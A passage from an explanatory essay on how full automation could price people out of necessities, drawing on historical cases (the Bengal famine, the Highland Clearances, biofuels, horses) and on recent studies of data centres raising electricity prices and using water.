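Better technology can therefore restore a service that an old network abandoned, as long as people have money and the inputs stay affordable. In the last two rows, new providers fail to enter the market even though people need the service just as much.

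The memory market shows how this works when an input is scarce. Manufacturers have decided to expand because prices are high, as the objection predicts, but new factories take years to build. Meanwhile, a company that wants to make a $150 phone has to compete with data centres for memory. Suppliers increasingly want contracts of up to five years, with 25 to 30 per cent of the cost paid in advance, according to an analyst quoted by Hindustan Times. Small phone makers will struggle to meet those terms, while people who can pay $600 for a phone will still find plenty of sellers.

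Customers may also be able to pay the full cost over time but not the initial investment. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American farms had no electricity, because private companies saw little profit in building long lines to scattered homes. The federal government then lent money at low interest, mostly to cooperatives that farmers had formed, and by the early 1950s about nine in ten farms were connected. New suppliers entered the market, but they needed public credit and did not have to earn a profit for investors. Farmers also had incomes to repay the loans.

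New suppliers offer less protection against the last part of Critch's story. If firms drain a shared aquifer or pollute the air without paying for the damage, a competitor can't stop them by selling people cheaper food. It might sell bottled water or clean air to people with money, but preventing the damage would take an enforceable law or an agreement among the firms.

### Should the economy aim for enough?

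If harm comes from maximising one thing, a society could tell companies and AI systems to aim for something else. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough while staying within limits. Each need has to be met separately, so a surplus of housing would not make up for a shortage of water. The limits come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which sets a minimum for social needs and a maximum for pressure on the environment.

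The port could satisfice by reserving 20 of its slots for food and selling the other 80 to the highest bidder. This would cost it 4,000 a day, or 8 per cent of its revenue. If the robot manufacturer offered 5,000 a container, the cost would rise to 94,000, or about 19 per cent. It could never exceed 20 per cent, because the port would give up only a fifth of its capacity. If the port grew to 1,000 slots and the town's needs stayed the same, the cost could not exceed 2 per cent. Protecting a fixed amount of necessities therefore becomes cheaper relative to the whole economy as capacity grows, but it stays expensive for resources that can't grow, such as land.

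O'Neill and colleagues propose much more than reserving capacity. They would cap the use of energy and materials, which could include limits on data centres' electricity and on compute. They would also tax activities that damage the environment, turn leading AI laboratories into non-profit organisations and provide universal public services. The services matter because a cap alone would not ensure that people could get essentials such as food. It would leave more energy for other users, but the richest of them could still outbid everyone else.

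They do not estimate what these measures would cost. A strict cap on compute would also limit useful work such as medical research, and might move data centres to countries without a cap. Someone would have to decide how much of each thing is enough, and if the threshold were too low, people would be counted as provided for while still in need. Existing companies and their shareholders would probably resist because they would lose profits and control.

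An old objection to replacing markets is that no planner could do the calculations needed to run an economy. O'Neill and colleagues reply that AGI might remove this obstacle and help societies allocate resources by need. But more computing power would not settle disagreements about what people need, or ensure that whoever ran the system acted on the answer. O'Neill and colleagues would leave these decisions to public deliberation and direct votes.

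A society can also set minimums without abandoning markets or growth. In many countries the law requires a postal company to deliver letters to remote addresses at the same price as everywhere else, even though it loses money on those deliveries. Other customers or taxpayers cover the loss.

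## What happened when people were priced out of food and land before?

Nobody has lived in a fully automated economy, but people have often lost food or land to others who could pay more, as in the Bengal famine of 1943, the Highland Clearances and the food crisis of 2007–2008. Some economists also compare workers with horses, which lost nearly all their work to engines.

### The Bengal famine of 1943

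In 1942 Japan conquered Burma, which put Bengal, then a province of British India, close to the front. The government spent heavily on military and civil construction there and paid for much of it by printing money. Britain promised to repay more than half of India's war spending later. Until then, India's central bank could count Britain's debt as an asset and print notes worth about two and a half times as much. Soldiers, construction workers and people in war industries had more to spend on food, which pushed up prices. Most farm labourers faced the same prices without having more to spend. Sen therefore calls the Bengal famine a "boom famine".

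He found wage and price records for unskilled men in Birbhum, a district in western Bengal. In this table, the figures for December 1941 equal 100.

| | Price of rice | Daily wage | Rice that a day's wage could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 38 |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 236 | 186 | 79 |

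A labourer who spent half his wages on rice in December 1941 would have needed twice his entire wage to buy the same amount in May 1943. The wage records come from one farm and one dairy, but figures for the whole province are similar. Between 1940 and 1943 the price of food grains nearly quadrupled, while farm wages rose by about 30 per cent.

Hunger then spread to people who sold things their neighbours could do without. Demand for fish, milk and haircuts collapsed in the countryside, and by the summer of 1943 the price of a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as it had in December 1941.

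In a survey of 386 villages, 9.6 per cent of fishing families and 4.6 per cent of farm labourers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3 per cent of peasant or sharecropping families. The authorities had taken many fishermen's larger boats to keep them from the Japanese. Rice growers were safer because they could eat their own crop, but Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, reports that 23 per cent of families had to sell or mortgage some or all of their rice land.

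Workers in Calcutta were much better protected. Employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million workers and dependants, because the city's factories, railways and port were essential to the war. Starving villagers walked to the city in search of food, and at least 100,000 of them were there by October.

The official inquiry estimated 1.5 million deaths. Sen estimated about 3 million, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna later estimated about 2.1 million. Estimates overall range from 0.8 million to 3.8 million, partly because many deaths went unregistered and researchers correct for this in different ways. The inquiry also counted deaths only up to the middle of 1944, but epidemics that followed the famine killed people for years.

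### Did Bengal have enough rice?

Sen calculated that Bengal's rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. With wheat included, the grain supply per person was about 9 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. He concluded that a fall in the food supply could not explain the 1943 famine.

Bowbrick (2020), in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics*, replies that the harvest figures could be wrong by 50 per cent in either direction, so comparing two years means very little. He puts the loss of the main crop in December 1942 at about 40 per cent, after drought, a cyclone and a fungus. He also argues that if there was no shortage, some people must have eaten two to six times as much as usual. Bowbrick, an agricultural economist, self-published this polemic. He claims that nobody has ever contested his criticisms,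 but Sen published a reply to an earlier version in 1986.

In The New York Review of Books, Mark Tauger argued that plant disease had sharply reduced the 1942 harvest. Sen answered that he had used the official inquiry's corrected figures, not its crop forecasts. *Professor Sen's explanations examined* argues that the cost of living in Bengal rose at much the same rate as elsewhere in India until the cyclone of October 1942 and the halt in trade between provinces. Sen's own price data partly fit this account. Rice in Birbhum cost only 14 per cent more in September 1942 than in December 1941, then nearly doubled in price by November. But much of that increase came before the cyclone struck in mid-October.

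Sen argues that farmers and traders held back the missing rice after the harvest, out of fear or in the hope of higher prices. Ó Gráda doubts that they held back much. In August 1943, 2,850 officers searched homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah and found enough food to last the city about a month. Searches in the countryside found about 300,000 tons, but the provincial government considered almost none of it surplus. Bengal normally grew about 9 million tons, which was barely enough to live on, so even a modest loss was dangerous.

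Ó Gráda puts most of the blame on wartime priorities. Bengal was supposed to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India in a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months because other provinces kept their grain. When officials in India asked London for food, the war cabinet offered 100,000 tons of barley and at most 50,000 tons of wheat. In September 1943 it decided not to divert ships from the war to carry more.

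Ó Gráda's own data show that the harvest doesn't fully explain the deaths. The crop fell most in western Bengal, but nearly two thirds of the excess deaths were in the east, which normally depended on rice from elsewhere. The evidence fits a real shortage that became deadly because the army, the cities and people with rising incomes got the food first. Bengal is therefore weaker evidence that a boom can cause starvation when food is plentiful, but strong evidence that labourers can starve when other buyers' incomes grow and their own do not.

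The government never declared a famine. Rules dating from 1883 would then have required it to provide food and paid work, and the governor said he did not have enough food for the rations. More grain arrived in the last months of 1943, followed by what Sen calls the largest rice crop in Bengal's history.

### The Highland Clearances

Between about 1750 and 1860, landlords in the Scottish Highlands removed tens of thousands of tenants, often to make room for sheep. Britain's growing cities and textile mills increased demand for mutton and wool, so sheep farmers could pay more rent than families who grew oats and kept a few cattle.

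A sheep farmer could pay a higher rent than the tenants without producing more from the land. Suppose the tenants of a glen produced goods worth 1,000 a year and needed 900 of that to live, so they could pay at most 100 in rent. A sheep farmer might produce only 600 from the same land, but if he spent 200 on shepherds and other costs, he could offer 400. The landlord would gain 300 by replacing the tenants, although the glen's output would fall by 400. To match the sheep farmer's offer, the tenants would have had to live on 600, two thirds of what they needed.

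If the tenants had owned the glen, the same offer would have made them richer. They could have stayed, or let the land for 400 a year and lived elsewhere on that income. Many Highlanders believed that their families' long occupation gave them a right to remain, but the courts recognised only the landlord's title.

The best-known clearances took place in Sutherland, in the far north, between 1807 and 1821. The estate moved thousands of people from inland valleys to small plots on the coast, and its agents pulled down or burned houses to stop them coming back. A jury acquitted one agent, Patrick Sellar, of causing deaths during the evictions. The county's population was larger in 1831 than in 1801, so the clearances there mainly moved people from good land to poor land within the county.

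Elsewhere in the Highlands, landlords wanted to keep people on the coast because they needed workers to collect and burn seaweed, whose ash was used to make soap and glass. They often made tenants' plots too small to support a family, so tenants had to take this work. They also backed an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. When cheaper materials ruined the seaweed business in the 1820s, the tenants' labour lost most of its value. Some of the same estates later paid for tenants to go to Canada or Australia.

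Potato blight struck in 1846 and left many coastal families without food. Charities, the government and some landlords sent supplies, which is partly why far fewer people died than in Ireland, where the blight affected many more people. But further evictions followed.

Tenants had almost no say in any of this, as fewer than 5,000 people in Scotland could vote before 1832. In the 1880s tenants refused to pay rent and occupied land, and an 1884 reform gave many of them the vote. Parliament passed a law in 1886 that protected small tenants from eviction and let a commission set fair rents. The law helped the families who remained but did not restore most of the land earlier families had lost.

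### Biofuels and food prices in 2007–2008

In the 2000s, fuel producers competed for crops with people who needed them for food. The United States and the European Union promoted fuel made from crops, and expensive oil made it more profitable. The economists C. Ford Runge and Benjamin Senauer calculated in 2007 that filling a large car's tank with ethanol took about 200 kilograms of maize, enough to feed one person for a year. At $200 a tonne, that maize cost $40. Many drivers would pay this for a tank of fuel, but it was nearly six weeks' income for someone living on a dollar a day.

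Much of the additional maize went to biofuel. According to the World Bank economist Donald Mitchell, world production rose by 51 million tonnes between 2004 and 2007, while American ethanol plants increased their use by 50 million tonnes. The food price rises of 2007–2008 caused hunger and riots in many countries, though nothing on the scale of the Bengal famine.

Estimates of how much biofuels contributed range from 3 to 75 per cent of the price rise. The lowest came from President Bush's Council of Economic Advisers and the highest from Mitchell. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), a research centre in Washington, produced one in between. They measured different things:

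| Estimate from 2008 | What it covered | Share of the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | Effect of American maize ethanol on world food prices over about a year | About 3% |
| IFPRI | Effect of faster growth in biofuels on grain prices, 2000–2007 | 30% |
| Mitchell | Biofuels and their indirect effects on food prices, 2002–2008 | 70–75% |

Mitchell first estimated how much of the price rise came from higher energy prices and a weaker dollar, then attributed most of the remainder to biofuels. He included the effects of low grain stocks, speculation and export bans in the biofuel share because he thought biofuel demand had caused them. This method can exaggerate the role of biofuels, because the remainder includes the effects of any other causes he left out of the first step. The Council's method can understate that role because it covers only one fuel from one country.

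The estimates also depend on how easily farmers can grow more and consumers can eat less. Suppose fuel producers want an additional 5 per cent of the world's main crops. Under the earlier price formula for scarce resources, the price rises by 38 per cent if the supply and demand elasticities add up to 0.15, but by only 10 per cent if they add up to 0.5. Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated these responses from the effects of good and bad harvests since the 1960s. They found that American ethanol policy, which used about 5 per cent of the calories in the world's four main crops, would raise food prices by about 30 per cent, or by 20 per cent if animals ate the by-products.

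Biofuels can't explain the whole crisis. The price of rice roughly tripled within about six months, although very little rice is made into fuel. Countries such as India and Vietnam had restricted exports to protect their own people, and importers rushed to buy what was left. Grain prices fell sharply in late 2008 as the world went into recession, even though ethanol production kept growing.

Farmers with grain to sell and owners of farmland gained from the high prices. Poor people in cities lost, and so did the many small farmers who buy more food than they sell. World Bank researchers estimated in 2008 that higher food prices had pushed about 100 million people into poverty. The United Nations' food agency at first reported that the number of hungry people had passed a billion in 2009, but it later revised its methods and found a much smaller increase. Many governments had shielded their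 people with subsidies, lower import taxes or export limits, though the export limits raised prices for countries that had to import food.

### What happened to horses

The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways spread across the country. Trains replaced stagecoaches on long routes, but people and goods still needed horses to reach the station. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over the work that horses still did. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at about 26 million in the late 1910s and had fallen to about 3 million by 1960. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages similarly rise while machines can do only part of the work, then collapse when machines can do all of it.

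The economic historian Gregory Clark points out that horses could always have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. Barnett makes the same argument about people and AGI. Farmers used roughly a quarter of America's cropland to feed horses and mules, and tractors let them grow food for people and other animals there instead. People therefore gained from this competition for land.

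Most horses did not starve. Owners bred fewer of them and sent many old ones to slaughter. The number has since recovered to between 6 and 7 million, mainly because people enjoy riding, racing and keeping them, so a horse's survival now depends largely on whether someone wants to pay for it.

In 1983 the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important to production, as horses had when farmers bought tractors. He did not think people had to share the horses' fate, and proposed shorter working hours and new ways to distribute income. Replying to the comparison in 2015, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee accepted that machines might greatly reduce demand for human labour, but argued that people, unlike horses, can own the machines and vote for a share of what the machines produce.

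This is a good reply for people as a group, who have legal rights that horses never had. It is less reassuring for a worker who owns no shares or land and whose government ignores them.

### What would be different in an automated economy?

The table compares the four cases. Political voice here means power over the people who made the decisions.

| | Was total output rising? | Did the losers own the resource? | Did they have a political voice? | Did relief come? |
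|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | War production was; the rice supply is disputed | Labourers did not; many small farmers sold land | Very little, since London controlled the ships | Too late for most victims |
| Highlands | Yes, in Britain as a whole | No | Almost none until the 1880s | Some food in the 1840s; secure tenancies in 1886 |
| Food crisis of 2007–2008 | Yes, until the recession | Mostly not; farmers with grain to sell gained | Often at home, but not over American or European fuel policy | Yes, but unevenly |
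| Horses | Yes | No | None | None, apart from owners who chose to keep them |

Economic growth did not protect the people who lost out in any of these cases, and growth alone would not protect people in an automated economy. Owning property helped much more, but it protects people only if they can get through a crisis without selling it. Small farmers in Bengal had to sell land to survive a single bad year.

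Being useful also protected people. Calcutta's workers received food because the war depended on them, and Highland landlords tried to keep their tenants while the seaweed business needed labour. Full automation would remove this protection, because no employer or army would have to feed people to get its work done.

Voting may not help much if the decisions that affect food prices are made in another country. In April 2008 Haiti's senate dismissed the prime minister after food riots, but Haitians could not vote on how much maize Americans turned into fuel. People could be in a similar position if foreign companies' AI systems bid up the price of food or energy on world markets.

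Many people today have more room for higher food prices than Bengal's labourers did. A household that spends 10 per cent of its income on food could still buy the same food at five times the price by spending half its income. People have much less room for higher rents, because a household that spends a third of its income on rent would have nothing left if the rent tripled.

People could also recover from the earlier shocks in ways that full automation might rule out. Rice became affordable again after a good harvest in Bengal, and evicted Highlanders could look for work in Glasgow or Canada. If machines could do every job more cheaply, wages might stay low everywhere, and moving would not help. But a rich automated economy could provide relief far more easily than wartime Bengal, where shipping grain left fewer ships for military supplies. Robots might also build ships and grow food much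 faster than people could in 1943.

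## Are data centres already making electricity and water harder to afford?

Data centres have raised electricity prices in parts of the United States, mainly where power stations or power lines were already close to their limits. Elsewhere researchers find little effect, and in some states prices fell while demand grew. Estimates of what data centres have added to household bills so far range from under $2 to about $18 a month, which most households can pay but some can't.

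Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (415 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world total, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Energy infrastructure construction and enterprises’ Artificial Intelligence development*. In the United States, their share was higher, at about 4.4 per cent in 2023, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are hiking electric bills for millions*. The campaign group Food & Water Watch puts it at 5.9 per cent in 2026. These figures include data centres that store files and run websites, so AI accounts for only part of the electricity used. Because data centres cluster in a few regions, they can affect prices there much more than their national share suggests.

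### How a data centre can raise a household's bill

Utilities in much of the United States buy electricity in wholesale markets. In each hour, the most expensive power station that has to run sets the price that all of them receive. Suppose a region can produce 800 megawatts from coal at $30 per megawatt-hour, 200 from gas at $50 and 100 from oil at $350. When customers want 900 megawatts, the price is $50. A new data centre that uses 150 megawatts raises demand to 1,050, so the oil plant has to run and every buyer in the market pays $350. If that happened in 100 hours a year and the price otherwise stayed the same, the average price over the year would rise by about $3.40 per megawatt-hour.

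Some grids also pay the owners of power stations in advance to be available in a future year. The grid operator forecasts peak demand and holds an auction for that much capacity. A planned data centre adds to the forecast, so it can raise bills before it is built, as the technology policy think tank ITIF points out in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026). Every power station that wins in the auction earns the same price, even if it was built decades ago. Part of any increase is therefore a scarcity rent, meaning extra income that owners receive because capacity is short.

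Power lines are the third cost. Regulators decide how to divide it among households, shops and factories after hearing proposals from utilities and groups of customers. Data centre companies can afford to hire experts for these hearings, according to the University of Florida. Many of the formulas divide costs by past consumption, so they assign no share to a data centre that hasn't been built yet.

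New data centres in Texas would probably raise household electricity bills more by increasing wholesale prices than by requiring new power lines. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models the effect of 371 announced projects, which would need a total of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In a representative case, they would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household electricity costs. A home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $16.40 more each month, about $11 of it because of higher wholesale prices and $5 for new lines.

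### What has happened to wholesale prices?

Cornell University researchers led by Fengqi You examined four large US grids between 2020 and 2025, along with about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres, and published the results in *Nature Energy* in November 2026. This table shows their estimates of how much data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 2025, as reported by CBS News in *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* and by Kantra in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*.

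| Area | Increase in wholesale price |
|---|---|
| Southern San Francisco Bay Area | Almost 20% |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | Almost 17% |
| Virginia | 15% |
| New York | No significant change |

Household bills rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices, because they also cover lines and other costs.

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, simulates which coal, gas and oil plants would have run each hour with and without data centres. It estimates that data centres raised US wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6 per cent on average. The estimated increase was about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10 per cent, in the region that includes northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centres. It was about $4 in the Pacific Northwest.

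Unlike the Cornell team, Kay and his co-authors found that data centres had very little effect on electricity prices in Texas or California. They estimate that data centres added less than $1 per megawatt-hour in Texas, and less than 75 cents in most of California even if they ran at full power all the time. The findings may differ partly because of the size of the areas studied. Kay and his co-authors treat most of a state as one market and leave out bottlenecks in the power lines within it, which can raise prices in a single metropolitan area. They think Texas avoided larger increases because it led the country in building new supply.

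Nobody outside the industry knows how much of their capacity data centres use, so estimates of their effect depend on the usage assumed. In 2025, data centres raised the total cost of running US coal, gas and oil plants by an estimated 10 to 15 per cent if the data centres always ran at full power, and by at most 5 per cent in the lowest scenario. These percentages are larger than the price effects partly because total cost rises with the amount of electricity produced, even if the price per unit stays the same.

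Power producers gained from the higher prices. In one of the middle scenarios, buyers paid them an extra $12.6 billion between 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, after covering the added cost of producing the electricity. About $5.6 billion of this came from competitive markets, where producers keep it. The rest came from places where regulators base prices on a utility's costs, and Kay and colleagues expect customers there to get it back eventually.

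The same model projects that by 2028, generation costs will rise by 60 per cent and wholesale prices by about half if companies build every planned data centre on time and run it constantly. The researchers regard this scenario as highly improbable. In the middle scenarios, costs rise by 20 to 30 per cent and prices by about a fifth. In the lowest, costs rise by 10 to 15 per cent. The researchers give no probabilities for these other scenarios. They assume that power companies build only what they have already announced, which is reasonable over two years because new plants often wait more than five years for a grid connection.

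Investors might not build enough even with more time. *AI for AI* (2026) models an investor who already owns power stations. Each new plant lowers the price the others earn, so the investor builds less as their portfolio grows. Wholesale prices in the model rise from $30 to between $46 and $49 per megawatt-hour over six years. A competitor with no existing plants would not have this reason to hold back.

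### Paying for power stations in advance

Capacity auctions have produced the largest price increases. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. The prices below come from Live in the Future, an unofficial site.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 |

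The price reached a legal cap in the last two of these auctions, and might have gone higher without it. The auction for 2027–28 also left PJM 6,625 megawatts short of the capacity it wanted. In the next auction, in July 2026, the price fell slightly to $325, according to Tom's Guide.

A household that draws 2 kilowatts when the whole region's demand peaks would account for about $21 a year at the 2024–25 capacity price and $243 at the 2027–28 price. This comparison exaggerates the change because 2024–25 was unusually cheap. PJM's total capacity bill has roughly tripled, from $8–10 billion a year to $27–30 billion.

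PJM's independent market monitor estimates that data centres account for 49 per cent of the $47.2 billion cost of three auctions, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026). Over four auctions, it puts their share at $29.4 billion. Businesses pay part of that, and some of the forecast demand may never appear. PJM once estimated that higher capacity costs would add 1.5 to 5 per cent to some household bills. Another estimate, for Maryland, is much higher, at an extra $168 to $216 a year, mainly because of data centres.

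### Who paid for the power lines?

The Cornell team also compared the grid costs that each group of customers caused in 2025 with what that group paid. Infrastructure spending across the four grids had risen from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion.

| | Costs caused | Amount charged |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | $8.25 billion | $3.12 billion |
| Households | Just under $3.5 billion | More than $16 billion |

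Data centres therefore paid 38 per cent of the costs they caused and left the remaining $5.13 billion to other customers. Households paid at least $12.5 billion more than the costs they caused. Even if households had covered the data centres' entire shortfall, that would explain only about 41 per cent of this excess. Other customers presumably caused the rest, so data centres are only part of the reason households overpaid.

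The result also depends on how we decide who caused a cost. Household demand has grown slowly, so a method that assigns costs to new demand assigns households little of the cost of a new line, even if they use it too. Still, households in New Jersey and Pennsylvania helped pay for upgrades that served data centres in Virginia, and the researchers say those households did not benefit from the upgrades.

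The study's most widely repeated figure is 76 per cent, but news reports differ on what it measures. Infobae's *Los centros de datos de IA castigan con facturas hasta un 76%* (2026) gives it as bills up to 76 per cent higher for rural and poorer households. CBS News describes increases in energy costs that were in some cases 76 per cent larger than those of urban residents. Kantra gives the most specific account, that the share of households spending more than 6 per cent of their income on energy rose 76 per cent more among rural households than among urban ones.

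Kantra's version describes a much smaller change than a 76 per cent higher bill. For example, if the share of urban households above the 6 per cent line rose by 1 percentage point, the rural share would have risen by 1.76 points. A household can also cross the line after a small increase in its energy bill. With an income of $30,000, it crosses when the bill exceeds $150 a month, so a rise from $149 to $151 would be enough.

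### Can new demand lower bills?

A large new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else by paying part of the fixed cost of power lines.

*AI for AI* reports a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle Group, which found that from 2019 to 2024 real electricity prices fell in the US states where demand grew fastest and generally rose where demand shrank. A county planning paper posted by the conservation group WWALS (2026) gives North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska as examples, and the PJM grid region as an exception. The pattern doesn't prove that demand lowered prices, since companies may have chosen states where electricity was cheap and plentiful. The data also end before most of the jump in PJM's capacity prices.

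Research with industry support has reached similar conclusions. EPRI (2026), a research institute funded largely by power companies, found that costs per unit fall as demand grows and saw no evidence that businesses' costs had shifted to households. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), which the Data Center Coalition funded, also found that rates had risen most where demand fell.

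Whether households gain depends on two effects. New demand spreads fixed costs, but it can raise the cost of producing each unit of electricity. The price per unit falls if

fixed share of the bill × (1 − fixed-cost growth ÷ demand growth) > variable share × rise in production cost per unit

Both growth figures are factors, so 10 per cent growth is written as 1.1. The table shows what share of the original bill would have to be fixed costs for the price to fall when demand grows by 10 per cent.

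| Rise in production cost per unit | If fixed costs stay the same | If fixed costs rise by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 35% | More than 52% |
| 20% | More than 69% | More than 81% |

The top left of the table describes a grid with spare power stations and lines, where customers probably gain. The bottom right describes a crowded grid that has to run expensive plants and build new lines. In the April version of their paper, Kay and colleagues work out similar conditions and conclude that new demand would lower bills only if fixed costs made up a very high share of them. The evidence from Berkeley and PJM is compatible, because demand can lower prices until it uses up the spare capacity.

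Some utilities expect households to gain. Georgia Power said in late 2025 that revenue from large customers would take about $8.50 a month off a typical household's bill from 2029. The saving depends on those customers arriving and staying long enough to pay for the power stations built for them.

Three recent studies more directly compare retail prices with estimates of what they would have been without new data centres. *Who Pays for Growth* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied US utilities from 2010 to 2024 and found that the arrival of data centres raised household electricity prices by 2.1 per cent and average prices by 2.7 per cent. The effects were smaller where the new demand made better use of the grid.

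Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci found a much larger effect in the years of the AI boom. To separate the effect of data centres from other local changes, they used the fibre-optic cables in place before the boom, which helped determine where companies built. Ten more data centres raised local electricity prices by 13 per cent, and prices rose more for households than for businesses.

Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania found nearly the opposite for households in a study of 385 data centres and 42 utilities, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. Data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised industrial prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour and household prices by $1.70, which adds $1.70 to the monthly bill of a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. These data centres explained only about 4 per cent of the rise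 in household prices at those utilities. Data centres that rent space to other firms had a discernible effect, but those belonging to the largest technology companies did not.

All three studies find that data centres raised household electricity prices on average, although they cover different years, utilities and kinds of data centre, and two of them disagree about whether households or businesses lose more. But most of the national increase in household prices has other causes. The Rhodium Group, which reports that these prices have risen by 33 per cent since 2019, also points to gas exports, wars, supply-chain costs and higher interest rates.

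### Have people lost access to electricity?

A household loses access when it cannot pay a higher bill and the utility cuts off its supply. Yañez-Barnuevo reports in *Data Center Resources* that US utilities did this about 3.5 million times in 2024 and perhaps 4 million times in 2025, and that 21 million households were behind on their bills. Some households may have lost power more than once.

These figures show that millions of people in a rich country already have trouble keeping their electricity on, but not how many of them would have kept it without data centres. Shut-offs also rise when people lose income, when other prices increase, or when states relax the rules on disconnecting customers. A better test would compare shut-offs in places with similar incomes and rules but different exposure to data centres. The price studies above did not measure shut-offs.

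An increase as large as the one in the Texas model would push only households with very little to spare below an affordability ratio of 1. Suppose a family has an income of $2,000 a month and necessities that cost $1,990. An extra $16.40 raises the cost to $2,006.40, and the family can no longer pay for everything. It might buy less food to keep the electricity on, and then it would not appear in the shut-off figures. A family with the same income whose necessities cost $1,500 would have less left to save but could still pay.

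The consultancy ICF has warned that household electricity rates in the PJM region could rise by 30 to 60 per cent by 2030, according to Tom's Guide. That would add $45 to $90 to a monthly bill of $150, although data centres would not be the only cause.

### Water

Many data centres evaporate water to cool their computers. Water News Network's *U.S. Data Centers Could Consume as Much Water as 10 Million Americans* describes an earlier Cornell projection for the end of the decade. Ten million people are about 3 per cent of the US population, and the projected total depends on how fast the industry grows. A national total also doesn't show where water will run short, because a town can't easily use spare water from hundreds of kilometres away.

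In The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people in Oregon, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons of water in 2021. That was more than a quarter of the city's total, nearly three times what the data centres had used five years earlier, and about as much as 3,200 average American families use at home. The city sued a newspaper to keep the figures secret, then released them in 2022 when it dropped the case. Google had agreed to pay nearly $30 million for new waterworks. The dispute was mainly about secrecy and future supply, and the figures do not show that any home went without water.

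In 2023, a drought left people in Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, without safe tap water. The reservoirs nearly ran dry, and the water company mixed salty water from an estuary into the supply. Residents then learned that Google planned a data centre nearby that would use 7.6 million litres a day, as much as 55,000 people use at home. Google had not built it yet, so the data centre could not have caused the shortage. After protests, Google changed the design to use air cooling, which takes much less water but usually more electricity.

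### What are governments and companies doing to protect households?

Several states now charge large users under separate rules. Ohio's rules of July 2025 require data centres to pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it, and to pay a fee if they leave early. New Jersey passed a law in June 2026 that makes large data centres pay for the infrastructure they need. According to the county paper posted by WWALS, many of these special tariffs still have no provision for data centres to use less power when the grid is under stress.

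Minimum payments protect other customers most when a data centre uses less power than its owner promised. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on capacity reserved for one data centre, which then uses half of it. If the company pays only for what it uses, other customers may have to cover the remaining $50 million. If it must pay for at least 85 per cent, they cover $15 million at most. Watten, an EPRI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that unused capacity was a clear way for data centres to raise prices in future, even if they had not done so in the past.

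Special tariffs do less to hold down wholesale prices. In the Texas model, power lines account for only about a third of the extra cost to households, so if data centres had to pay for all their own lines, households would still pay the other two thirds. A poorly designed rule could even raise household bills. If data centres are excluded from the group that shares transmission costs, the modelled increase for households grows from 1.64 to 1.87 cents per kilowatt-hour. Building new gas plants near the data centres cuts the increase to 0.92 cents.

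In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the new power stations and grid upgrades that their data centres need. Anthropic has separately said it will cover any increase in electricity prices that its data centres cause. The pledge is voluntary, and Food & Water Watch argues that it could leave costs with other customers even if the companies keep it. Owners of new power stations often have to pay for their own grid connections, and they may recover that money by charging more in the wholesale market.

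It is too early to know whether the pledge has lowered anyone's bill. The Cornell figures stop in 2025, before the companies signed the pledge and before many of the state rules could have much effect. A later study would need to separate the pledge's effect from the effects of those rules and of new power stations that companies would have built anyway.

Data centres could also avoid some of these costs by using less power when demand peaks. The Cornell researchers found that cutting consumption during 22 hours of peak demand a year could reduce the need for expensive grid upgrades. In the earlier example with the oil plant, the data centre would only need to cut its use from 150 megawatts to 100 to keep the price at $50. Companies with data centres in several regions could move some computing elsewhere during those hours.

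Texas went further in August 2026 and paused grid approvals. A pause can stop demand from growing faster than supply, but it does not reduce the electricity that existing data centres use. It would lower prices only if developers kept building power stations and lines in the meantime. Some may wait to see whether the new customers will come.

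## Could property income or public support replace wages?

People could live well without wages if they received enough income from property or the state, as many retired people in rich countries already do. An automated economy could probably afford this for everyone. But ownership is so unequal that most people could not rely on property alone, and a fixed payment would lose value if necessities became much more expensive.

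### The case for optimism

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that full automation will make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but leave "most people vastly better off". It argues that wages are a good guide to living standards today only because most people get most of their income from work. After full automation, people would live on investments, rent and government payments, while trillions of AI workers and robots produced far more than human workers ever did.

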